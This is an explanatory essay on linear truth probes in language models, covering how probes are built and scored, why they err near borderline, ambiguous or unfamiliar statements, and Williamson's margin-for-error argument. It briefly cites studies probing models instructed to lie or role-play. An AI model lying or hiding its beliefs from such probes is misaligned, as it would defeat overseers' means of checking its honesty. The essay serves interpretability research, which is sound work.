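# How linear truth probes lose accuracy on borderline, ambiguous and unfamiliar statements

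## Linear truth probes and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. A linear truth probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one of those lists and uses it to classify the sentence as true or false. Researchers build such probes because a model's output is an imperfect guide to what the model has worked out internally. For example, the same model will state that the Earth orbits the Sun but deny it when asked to play Aristotle. The probes do well on plain sentences about cities or Spanish vocabulary. It is much less clear whether their accuracy falls close to the line between true and false, where one would expect the model's own answers to get worse. If it does fall, it is also unclear whether a better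 probe could recover the loss or whether no reading of the model could.

"The city of Paris is in France" is a clear case. "A man 178 centimetres tall is tall" is borderline, since "tall" neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to apply. "Georgia borders Turkey" is ambiguous because it is true of the country but false of the American state. "Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco" is unfamiliar. It is true and as definite as the sentence about Paris, but few of a model's training texts will have mentioned the town. A probe might go wrong on any of the last three, for different reasons.

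### From a sentence to a list of numbers

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's list using its current values and information from other tokens. A token's list at one layer is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B, among other models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 entries, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations to choose from.

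Most studies choose the last token. In these models information flows only forward, so the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on the later word "France", and only the last position has access to the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this by experiment. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true, then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run in which the city was Toronto. The replacements that pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true" were at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model stores a summary of the statement at its end, and they read the activation at the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word,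 so that those ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or not.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found that probes separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from the early to middle layers on, but separate true from false sums only in much later layers. The middle layers tend to work best for simple facts, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced this pattern on two older models. A probe at a badly chosen layer can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how close a statement lies to the line between true and false.

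### Two ways to build a probe

Both methods start from statements labelled true or false and the activation of each. The simpler one takes the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and the mean of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The resulting vector w, called the truth direction, points from the average activation for false statements to the average activation for true ones. To score a new activation x, the probe multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adds the products, which gives w·x. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the probe labels the statement true.

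The other method, logistic regression, searches for the weights w and a constant b that make the quantity

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and to 0 for the false ones. The formula turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the statement is true.

An invented example with two entries per activation instead of 4,096 shows how the methods work and where they differ. Two true statements have activations (4, 2) and (2, 2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is w = (2, 1). The four statements score 10, 6, 4 and 2. The means score 8 and 3, and a threshold halfway between them, at 5.5, classifies all four statements correctly. A new statement at (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, so the probe classifies it as true. Another at (1.7, 1.9) scores 5.3, just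 below the threshold, so the probe classifies it as false.

Logistic regression treats the same four points differently. When a straight line can separate the classes completely, and nothing penalises large weights, it settles on the line that leaves the widest gap. Here that is the vertical line at 1.5 on the first entry, and the second entry drops out. The statement at (3, 1) is still true. The one at (1.7, 1.9) has changed sides. Two reasonable probes, both perfect on their training data, disagree about a statement near the boundary, meaning here the point at which a probe's verdict changes. (A statement's own passage from true to false, as a man grows taller, is a boundary of another sort, and nothing guarantees that the two coincide.)

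Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of means for a related reason. If another feature of the text points partly along the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its probe away from that feature. This can help the probe separate true from false statements in the training data, but it makes the probe a less accurate estimate of the truth direction. When they added each probe's direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, the difference of means changed the model's true-or-false answers more than the alternatives did in seven of eight conditions. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses class means, because probes tuned more closely to their training data transferred less well to new answer formats.

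### Rankings, verdicts and probabilities

Accuracy is the share of a probe's verdicts that match the labels, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it this way for a probe that detects errors. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed. Poulis and colleagues found values near 0 when they applied early-layer probes trained on affirmative statements to negated ones.

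A probe is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often statements are true, so about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, and it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Lower is better, and a probe that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), worked examples in the prompt generally made probes more accurate on quiz and exam questions but did not reliably improve their calibration.

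A probe can also rank statements perfectly and still misclassify half of them. Suppose a change of format, such as wrapping each statement in chat markup, subtracts (2, 1) from every activation in the example above. Every score drops by 5, to 5, 1, −1 and −3. The true statements still score higher than the false ones, so AUROC remains 1, but all four scores are now below the threshold of 5.5 and the probe classifies every statement as false. In general, adding a fixed list of numbers d to every activation adds the constant w·d to every score, which preserves their order but moves them all relative to the threshold.

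Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on plain text and applied them to statements in a chat format. At suitable layers AUROC was 0.92 for one model and 0.99 for another, but the scores as a whole had shifted, so the researchers compared differences between scores instead of relying on the raw values. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had the same problem with a classifier that was a small neural network, not a linear probe. They tested it on 245 sentences written by a model. With activations from the 28th of 32 layers, AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64%. The classifier labelled most of the sentences true, when just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to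 71%.

A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar material is weak evidence that the model's activations no longer distinguish true from false. AUROC is a better guide, though a low AUROC for one probe may only mean that a different probe was needed. Any claim about a limit on probes depends on separability, which is how well the best probe of a given kind can do.

AUROC can also hide failures near the boundary. Suppose that one in ten true statements and one in ten false statements in a test set are borderline. The probe gives these middling scores in random order and ranks all other true-false pairs correctly. Only one pair in a hundred then consists of two borderline statements, and the probe gets half of those right, so its AUROC is 0.995 even though it is guessing on the borderline statements. Measuring performance near the boundary requires scoring those statements separately.

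### Asking the model instead

The obvious alternative to a probe is a verbal report, which is the model's own answer when asked whether a statement is true. One can use the word the model produces or the probability it assigns to "true", which is more informative. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call this probability P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measure the probability of "(A)". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a large and varied set of these items, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

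The model did worse on answers it had produced itself. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues conjecture that a model's own answers may lie near its decision boundary, whereas options written by someone else are easier to classify. They also mention overconfidence as another possible cause.

Scoring a model's verbal reports also requires a threshold. Azaria and Mitchell found that their model generally gave "true" a higher probability than "false", so they compared the ratio of the two probabilities with its average across statements. A comparison is therefore biased towards the probe if it tunes the probe's threshold but fixes the threshold for the model's answer at 50%.

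A probe's score also depends partly on whether the model has been asked to judge the answer, because some of the information the probe reads appears only after that request. Jang and colleagues had models answer questions and then judge the answers. A probe on the activation at the end of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.741. This rose to 0.812 after the model had processed the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and to 0.818 just before it gave its verdict.

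### The first results, and what they left out

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and companies. They trained their classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the subject matter. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for another. Giving the first model worked examples and asking it whether sentences were true yielded about 54% accuracy.

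Marks and Tegmark then showed that a linear probe was enough. In the larger models, the activations of true and false statements formed visibly separate groups when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. Probes also worked on subjects very different from the ones they were trained on. A probe trained only on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. A rival explanation was that the probes only detected how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on that property alone, and these did worse than chance on some datasets.

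This is good evidence that these models represent truth, or something very like it, as a direction. We can learn little from it about the boundary between true and false, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements. They left out cities that share a name with another listed city. One of them, a Spanish speaker, went through the vocabulary by hand and deleted words with several viable translations. From a set of claims labelled elsewhere by volunteers or paid raters, they kept only those on which the labellers agreed. These choices suited their aim of studying how models represent truth without testing how much they know. The number comparisons include close pairs such as fifty-one and fifty-two, but "larger than" has a precise cutoff, unlike "tall", and the dataset's single accuracy score combines close and distant pairs.

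### Three things a probe might be tracking

Studies of "truth" in language models try to detect three different things: whether a statement is true in the world, which is what the labels record; whether the model represents it as true, which may be mistaken; and whether an answer the model itself has given is correct. The distinction makes no difference for the sentence about Paris, but it can change how a probe is scored on the one about Tiztoutine. If a model wrongly places the town in Niger, a probe that perfectly detects what the model represents as true will label the true sentence false and be scored as wrong.

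*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated two of the targets, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Four models answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu fitted a direction to the difference between correct and incorrect answers in one subject and applied it to the other, looking only at cases where the model's judgement was wrong. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Although the direction was fitted using correctness labels, the signal that transferred between subjects was closer to the model's own judgement. Lu kept only judgements in which the model put the chance of being correct at 30% or less or at 70% or more, so the result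 does not cover cases where the model was less certain.

A model's statements may also differ from what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to speak as historical figures, which it did convincingly. Yet the probe scores for the figures' outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They caution that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than belief.

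For borderline statements, even the labels are doubtful. Azaria and Mitchell's test included the sentence "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day". Three human judges marked it false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. If a probe classifies that sentence as true, the result counts as an error, and the score doesn't show whether the probe, the model or the label is at fault.

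## The margin-for-error argument and what it predicts for probes

Some of the errors that probes make near the boundary between true and false will come from unrepresentative training statements or a badly placed threshold, and better methods would remove them. Other errors might remain even under the best possible reading of a model's activations, and these would make up an irreducible margin. One reason to expect such a margin comes from the philosophy of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that people cannot always know what state their own minds are in, however carefully they attend to it.

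### A morning of slow warming

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, meaning that they would know it after doing all they could to settle the question. Having hands is not luminous, because someone who is blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to tell, as Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* (2008). Feeling cold and being in pain are much better candidates, since it seems natural to think that nobody could be in pain without being able to know it.

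Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, traces his argument to a puzzle about perception. In a long row of rods, each rod might be impossible to distinguish from its neighbours by length, although the first and last visibly differ. In 1992 he used such limits on discrimination to argue that knowledge requires a margin for error. He extended the argument to a very wide range of conditions in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), and the book adopted it from that paper.

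His main example is a person who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The warming is so gradual that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Number the milliseconds from 0 to n. (If the morning lasts six hours, n is 21.6 million.) Four premises then conflict:

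1. If she feels cold at moment i, she knows at moment i that she feels cold.
2. If she knows at moment i that she feels cold, she feels cold at moment i + 1.
3. She feels cold at moment 0.
4. She does not feel cold at moment n.

By premise 3 she feels cold at moment 0, so by premise 1 she knows it, and by premise 2 she still feels cold at moment 1. By premises 1 and 2 again, she feels cold at moment 2. Repeating this step up to moment n shows that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 4.

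Premises 3 and 4 are part of the story, so premise 1 or premise 2 must be false. Premise 1 is the claim that feeling cold is luminous, and premise 2 is the margin premise. Williamson keeps the margin premise and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. The woman still knows at dawn that she is cold. His conclusion implies only that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it. Weatherson (2004) observes in *Luminous Margins* that such moments are always borderline cases of the condition.

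The derivation resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. But that paradox would need the premise "if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next". Williamson's premise is weaker because it applies only when she knows that she feels cold. The argument also works for conditions that aren't vague. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2013) imagines a condition defined as having at least 100 units of some sensation. Someone with exactly 100 units is at the edge of this sharply defined condition and faces the same difficulty.

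### Why knowledge might need a margin

The argument for the margin premise relies on the idea that knowledge excludes luck. Suppose a prankster has put a screen outside your window that shows a film of rain, and it happens to be raining. Your belief that it is raining is true, but you would still have believed it if the rain had just stopped. Srinivasan uses this example to support a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if it is true in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe it.

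Suppose that at the last moment when the woman feels cold, she believes that she does. If she would still believe it a millisecond later, when she no longer feels cold, her true belief could too easily have been false. The margin for error is the zone around a boundary in which even a correct judgement could too easily have been wrong.

Berker objects that safety alone does not yield the margin premise. Safety requires only that she not falsely believe she feels cold in any similar case, whereas the margin premise requires that she feel cold in every similar case, whether or not she believes that she does. If she stops believing that she feels cold at the exact millisecond the feeling stops, she never has a false belief all morning. Williamson could derive the margin premise from safety by assuming that whoever believes she feels cold at one moment still believes it at the next, but then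 she would still believe it at noon, when she no longer feels cold.

Many defenders of luminosity think that a feeling and the belief about it are connected, so that if someone believes after full reflection that she feels cold, she does. Berker therefore doesn't suppose that the two would stop together by luck. Weatherson describes one possible connection, in which the same brain state is both the feeling and the belief, so the belief could not outlast the feeling. He allows that Williamson's argument may well succeed when a different part of the brain forms the judgement by inspecting the feeling. Berker makes a similar concession about the temperature outdoors. Our sense of it is inexact, so it would be an accident if someone's opinion changed exactly when the temperature crossed some value.

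### The dispute about confidence

Williamson's official defence of the margin premise relies on confidence, and he designed it to work even if the woman stops believing she feels cold at the same moment she stops feeling cold. It uses a stricter version of safety, on which a belief is knowledge only if it is also true in similar cases where the person is almost as confident, even if their confidence there falls short of belief. Because the woman's confidence fades gradually, she is nearly as confident at the first moment she no longer feels cold as she was a millisecond before, so her last true belief that she feels cold is not knowledge.

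Berker replies with an invented unit of felt cold, the freezon. Over the morning the feeling falls from 50 freezons to −50, and the woman's confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 1 to 0. If f is the feeling and c the confidence, then

f = 100c − 50.

She counts as believing that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8, and as feeling cold when the feeling is above 30 freezons. Her confidence reaches 0.8 at exactly 30 freezons. At 30.1 freezons she feels cold and believes it, with confidence 0.801. At 29.9 her confidence is 0.799, and she neither feels cold nor believes that she does. Her beliefs are correct all morning, yet under the stricter safety condition she does not know at 30.1 that she feels cold. Berker finds this absurd, since her beliefs seem to be as reliable as they could be. He compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real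 light changes colour instantly, but we are still right to rely on such lights.

Srinivasan defends both versions of safety. On the simpler one, she argues, safety also covers cases that could easily have happened, so it is not enough for the woman to stop believing at the right moment on this morning. People tend to believe the same thing in very similar circumstances. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Likewise, someone whose sensation is barely too warm to count as feeling cold is disposed to believe that she feels cold. She does believe it in some very similar case, and that is enough for the margin premise. Srinivasan accepts that this defence fails if feeling and belief are necessarily connected.

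Srinivasan handles that possibility by appealing to confidence. In one example, Henry watches glasses fill with water, and his confidence that a glass is at least half full rises in step with the water level. He never has a false belief about this, but he is a poor judge because he is 20% confident when the glass is only a fifth full. Berker's subject has the same pattern of confidence. Srinivasan's most persuasive example is Mirra, who sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra is 70% confident that the first row is real, just enough for belief, and 69% confident that the second is. She has no false beliefs, but it sounds odd to say she knows the first row is real. Srinivasan adds that a condition would be luminous if confidence jumped from 0 to 80% exactly where the condition began. She and Berker agree that physical systems rarely behave like that.

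Mirra, though, is looking at something outside herself. Srinivasan concedes that a defender of luminosity could accept her verdict about barns but reject it for feelings, by denying that we know our own minds in anything like the way we know our surroundings. Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive luminosity*, argues roughly this. On his account, the pain itself supports a person's belief that they are in pain. A false belief could never have that support, so the possibility of one nearby does not prevent the true belief from being knowledge. The abstract of *Anti-luminosity* rejects Williamson's argument about feeling cold but keeps two weaker results: people do not always know whether they feel cold, and they can know something without being in a position to know that they know it.

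The dispute is therefore mainly about self-knowledge. Even Berker and Weatherson allow that the margin-for-error argument has force when one thing inspects another. A language model's answer looks much more like inspection, because later layers compute it from the activations of earlier ones.

### The prediction for the model's own answers

The predictions below are inferences from these philosophers' argument, which was not about probes.

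Suppose a model judges statements of the form "This river is longer than 500 kilometres", each naming a real river, and that its later layers compute the answer from an estimate of the river's length encoded in its activations. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, those layers compute a continuous function, so a small enough change in the activations makes only a small change in the probability of "true". The probability can change steeply, but it cannot jump. This continuity plays the same role for the model as Srinivasan's assumption about dispositions does for people. If the encoded estimates for rivers of 503 and 497 kilometres are almost the same, and nothing else distinguishes the two cases, the model will give "true" almost the same probability in both.

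Verbal reports should therefore be reliable for the Danube and for a short stream, and less reliable for rivers close to 500 kilometres long. It is less clear that they would fail for Williamson's reason. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) gives the example of a person who says they are thinking about dogs, which we normally take to reflect something about their state of mind. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behaviour alone cannot establish the same for a language model, since its answers may come from matching surface patterns in the text. A model might do badly on rivers of about 500 kilometres because the question is hard, without misreading its own state.

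### Two rival predictions for probes

Whether reading the activations directly helps near the boundary depends on where the margin arises.

The model's errors might arise in reporting. Suppose that the lengths encoded in the middle layers are never wrong by more than 5 kilometres, but later layers use them so crudely that the model's answers can be wrong for any river between 450 and 550 kilometres. A good probe on the middle layers would then be unreliable only between 495 and 505 kilometres, so it would classify a river of 510 kilometres correctly even where the model's answer is wrong.

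The margin might instead lie in the activations that the probe reads. If the encoded lengths are wrong by up to 50 kilometres, the activations might encode 490 kilometres for a 530-kilometre river and 510 for a 470-kilometre river. Any probe that relies on those estimates will get both rivers wrong and fail across the same range as the model's answers.

The two sources of error can also combine. If the encoded lengths are off by up to 20 kilometres and the later layers introduce up to 30 kilometres of further error, the probe would be unreliable within 20 kilometres of the boundary, and the model's answers would be unreliable within 50 kilometres.

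*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) draws a matching distinction for a different purpose. It separates the information that a system contains, which someone examining its internal states could in principle recover, from the information that shapes its conclusions and the information that shapes its judgements about whether those conclusions are justified. Agolli argues that a language model's sensitivity to its own errors can be unavailable when it assesses its own reasoning, whereas we tend to assume that people can use whatever such sensitivity they have. In one experiment that Agolli cites, researchers planted representations of known concepts in models' internal states and then asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded on about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions. This suggests that models can fail to report much of the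 information they contain, though the experiment concerned planted concepts and not whether a statement is true.

One of the two predictions is easier to confirm than the other. If a probe is accurate on statements close to the boundary where the model's answers are wrong, the information must have been present in the activations, even if the model did not use it. If the probe fails too, the information may be missing, but it may also be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. A computer can read activations precisely enough to distinguish any two that differ, but the probe also has to use the differences that go with truth. Srinivasan similarly points out that someone may be able to tell French from German by sound without being in a position to know which one is French.

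### Where the transfer is weakest

Williamson's argument is about knowledge, but studies of probes measure accuracy. The woman in Berker's example is right all morning, and the dispute is about whether she also knows. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.51 to the claim that a river is longer than 500 kilometres when the river is just over that length, and 0.49 when it is just under. Its accuracy and AUROC on these rivers are both perfect. By Williamson's standard, its verdicts near the boundary still do not count as knowledge. Berker might accept them as reliable, and no test score could settle the disagreement.

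The argument predicts errors only if we add the plausible premise that, in a large enough set of statements near the boundary, some of the errors that could easily happen will happen. Finding such errors would not confirm Williamson's argument, since ordinary random variation in the activations would also produce them. Berker points out that the argument does not apply to justified belief, because a person can be justified in believing something false. Someone could have good reason to trust a probe's classification near the boundary even if it never amounts to knowledge.

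It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs, and safety, as Williamson and his critics discuss it, is a condition on beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) warns against treating every internal representation as a belief, and against inferring that a model has knowledge because it stores information.

A second difference is that feeling cold is a state of the person judging it, while a river's length is not a state of the language model. Most probes learn from labels that record truth in the world, so their task is closer to judging the temperature outdoors, where Berker accepts the argument. This makes errors near the boundary more likely but less interesting, because a model with only a rough idea of a river's length will lack the information to get those cases right, however good anyone's access to its internal states. A probe for what the model represents as true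 would be a closer parallel to feeling cold. But researchers would need labels for the model's state, and near the boundary they would often have to take them from the model's own answers, which the probe was supposed to improve on.

The morning example also includes millions of cases that barely differ from one another, whereas statements come in whole words. Replacing one river's name with another changes the input abruptly, and the activations may change a great deal even if the rivers are almost equal in length. Researchers would have to measure whether a series of statements produces a gradual series of activations.

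Finally, a probe's user is an outside observer who also has limits. The user chooses the layer, the training statements and the method, and two reasonable methods can label the same statement near the boundary differently, as in the earlier example with four training statements. A user whose probe was right could easily have trained the one that was wrong. By the safety condition, that user would not know whether the statement was true, even if the activations separated true from false statements perfectly.

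High overall accuracy would be weak evidence that a probe is reliable near the boundary, because statements there are a selected group, and accuracy can be much lower in such a group. In an invented example of Agolli's, an AI agent's assessment of its own conclusions is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, but wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion that the agent keeps. If a probe's errors near the boundary come from the user's choice of training statements, refitting it on statements close to the boundary could remove them, so those errors would not belong to the irreducible margin.

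## Why errors rise near a boundary, and how to tell the causes apart

Suppose a probe scores rivers by how far they exceed 500 kilometres, and each score is off by some amount that varies from river to river. Let m be a river's true distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Let the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. The probe misclassifies a river when the error carries its score across the boundary, which happens with probability

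error rate = Φ(−|m|/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z.

With s = 1, the error rate is 2.3% at m = 2, 15.9% at m = 1 and 40.1% at m = 0.25. If s is 20 kilometres, these values of m correspond to rivers 40, 20 and 5 kilometres from the boundary. Halving the noise to 10 kilometres lowers the error rate for the river at 5 kilometres from 40.1% to 30.9%. At m = 0, the error rate is 50% for any amount of noise.

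Every noisy classifier therefore gets worse near its boundary, and a probe should be expected to do the same. In this model the error rate exceeds 10% within 1.28s of the boundary, so reducing s from 20 kilometres to 10 narrows this zone from 26 kilometres on either side to 13. Overall accuracy also depends on the choice of test statements. With s = 20, the probe misclassifies about 8% of river lengths spread evenly from 400 to 600 kilometres, but 2% if they are spread evenly from 100 to 900.

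The bell curve is a reasonable simplification. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that probe scores within each class, true or false, largely follow one. In that case AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the average true and false scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. AUROC is 0.76 when d is 1 and 0.98 when d is 3. The finding supports the bell curve for whole classes of statements, but not specifically for those near a boundary.

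The noise also depends partly on the probe, as their formula shows. Suppose the true and false averages differ by 3 on each of two entries of the activation, but the noise has standard deviation 1 on the first entry and 3 on the second. A difference-of-means probe weights both entries equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.91. The best linear probe gives the first entry nine times the weight of the second and reaches 0.99.

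### Noise in a network that repeats itself exactly

This way of modelling judgements comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to people. The theory assumes that the same image produces a somewhat different internal value each time someone sees it, as *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* explains. Researchers can measure this noise by showing people the same items twice and counting how often they give the same response. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies this method to reading.

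A language model would pass that test because, apart from tiny rounding differences, it computes the same activation whenever it processes the same text. The noise in a probe's score is variation between statements that are equally far from the boundary. Two rivers of 520 kilometres may get different scores because their names differ, or because training texts mention one more often. An error rate of 15.9% means that the probe misclassifies about 16 in 100 such rivers, and it will misclassify the same 16 every time.

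Running the model again therefore does not help, but rewording the statement may. Suppose that s = 1 combines a part that is fixed for each river, with standard deviation 0.6, and an independent part that changes with the wording, with standard deviation 0.8 (the variances add to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1). Averaging the scores of four independent paraphrases divides the second variance by four, which lowers s to 0.72 and the error rate at m = 1 from 15.9% to 8.3%. With unlimited paraphrases, the error rate falls only to 4.8%, because rewording cannot correct a mistaken river length.

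### What no reading could remove

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Let η be the probability that a statement is true given the information available to the classifier. The best classifier answers "true" whenever η is above one half, so it errs with probability min(η, 1 − η). The Bayes error is the average of that probability over all statements, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this fact to estimate it. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), by the same researchers, defines a best possible AUROC in a similar way.

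Suppose a classifier can use only the model's encoded estimate of a river's length, the estimate has a standard deviation of 20 kilometres, and true lengths are spread evenly around the 500-kilometre boundary. Of the rivers with an encoded length of 505 kilometres, 59.9% are longer than 500. The best possible classifier labels them all as longer and is wrong about the other 40.1%, an error rate that changing the weights or threshold can't reduce.

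Averaging min(p, 1 − p) over a well-calibrated probe's probabilities can overestimate the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues point out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated while giving every statement the same probability. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, that probability would be 0.5 and the estimated Bayes error would be 50%, even if the activations separated the two groups completely.

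Another difficulty is that the Bayes error, taken literally, would be zero for any statement with a definite truth value. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard models of this kind, different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. It also presented an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. A reader with unlimited abilities could therefore reconstruct the sentence, look up the river in an atlas and never make a mistake.

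However, that reader would be consulting the atlas rather than the model. An irreducible margin is a more useful idea if the best possible reading may process the activations in any way but may not add facts of its own. Researchers can approximate this by testing a probe on rivers that were absent from its training data, since the probe cannot have stored their lengths during training. This safeguard is weaker for sums, because a flexible enough probe could learn to add the numbers in "37 + 15 = 52" itself. Its success would not show that the model had added them.

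### Why a linear probe can do worse than the model

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any reading can recover. Let T be the truth value of a statement and R the activations. Their mutual information, I(T; R), measures in bits how much R reduces uncertainty about T. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

A probe's score is a function of the activations, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about truth than they do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this theorem to grammatical probes and concludes that activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because each can be computed from the other.

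The theorem also applies to the model's own answer. Later layers compute the answer from an earlier layer's activations, so the answer cannot contain more information than those activations. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) makes the related point that what a model could extract from its activations is an upper limit on what it does extract. So if a probe is less accurate than the model's answer, there is a more accurate way to read those activations.

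A linear probe at one layer may fall short for several reasons. It usually reads only the last token, whereas later layers can also draw on the others. It may also read the statement before the model has processed a request to judge it, and Jang and colleagues found that this matters. Finally, the probe computes only a weighted sum, which cannot capture some simple patterns. Suppose two entries of an activation are each 1 or −1, and a statement is true when they match. The true statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. If a later layer multiplies the two entries and stores the product, a linear probe on that layer is always right.

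The multiplication made the existing information easier to use without adding any. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of usable information based on how well a restricted class of predictors can perform. In the paper's example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with a topic label as the plain text, but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. By this measure, computation can create usable information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes the same pattern in image classifiers, where later layers can be easier for a linear classifier to use even though no layer contains more information than the one before.

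A linear probe tests whether a model encodes information linearly, which is narrower than testing whether the model has the information. *Conditional probing* (2021) treats a probe's form as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. When a linear probe fails, that hypothesis may be wrong even though the model has the information.

### Causes that lie in the probe

A fixed probe, meaning one trained on one kind of statement and tested unchanged on another, may fail because the truth direction differs between the two kinds. If the noise is the same in every direction, an angle of θ between the two directions multiplies each statement's measured distance from the boundary by cos θ. At 60 degrees distances halve, so the error rate at m = 2 (two standard deviations of the noise from the boundary) rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. At 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance. At 120 degrees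 it errs more often on clearer statements, misclassifying 69.1% at m = 1 and 84.1% at m = 2.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is the most distinctive sign of rotation. Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing a score with an AUROC of a gives an AUROC of 1 − a, so a probe at 0.1 still ranks statements by something closely related to truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other types of true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each.

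A smaller rotation only lowers AUROC towards 0.5, which could equally mean that the activations no longer distinguish true from false. Training a new probe on the same kind of statement can separate these causes. If the new probe does well on held-out statements, the activations still distinguish true from false. Refitting changes the probe as well as the data, so the comparison needs care. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of an instruction to lie to rivals but not to allies. Probes refitted on each version's truthful exchanges had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the deceptive exchanges, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Much of the apparent difference between instructions therefore came from the refitting. It is safer to include the problematic statements in the training data and to score both probes on the same test set.

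A shifted threshold produces a different pattern of errors. Suppose that true statements lie at m = 1, false ones at m = −1, and s = 1. With the threshold at 0, the probe labels 84.1% of the true statements and 15.9% of the false ones as true. If a change of format effectively moves the threshold to 1, these figures fall to 50% and 2.3%, and accuracy drops from 84.1% to 73.9%. AUROC does not change, but most of the errors are now true statements labelled as false.

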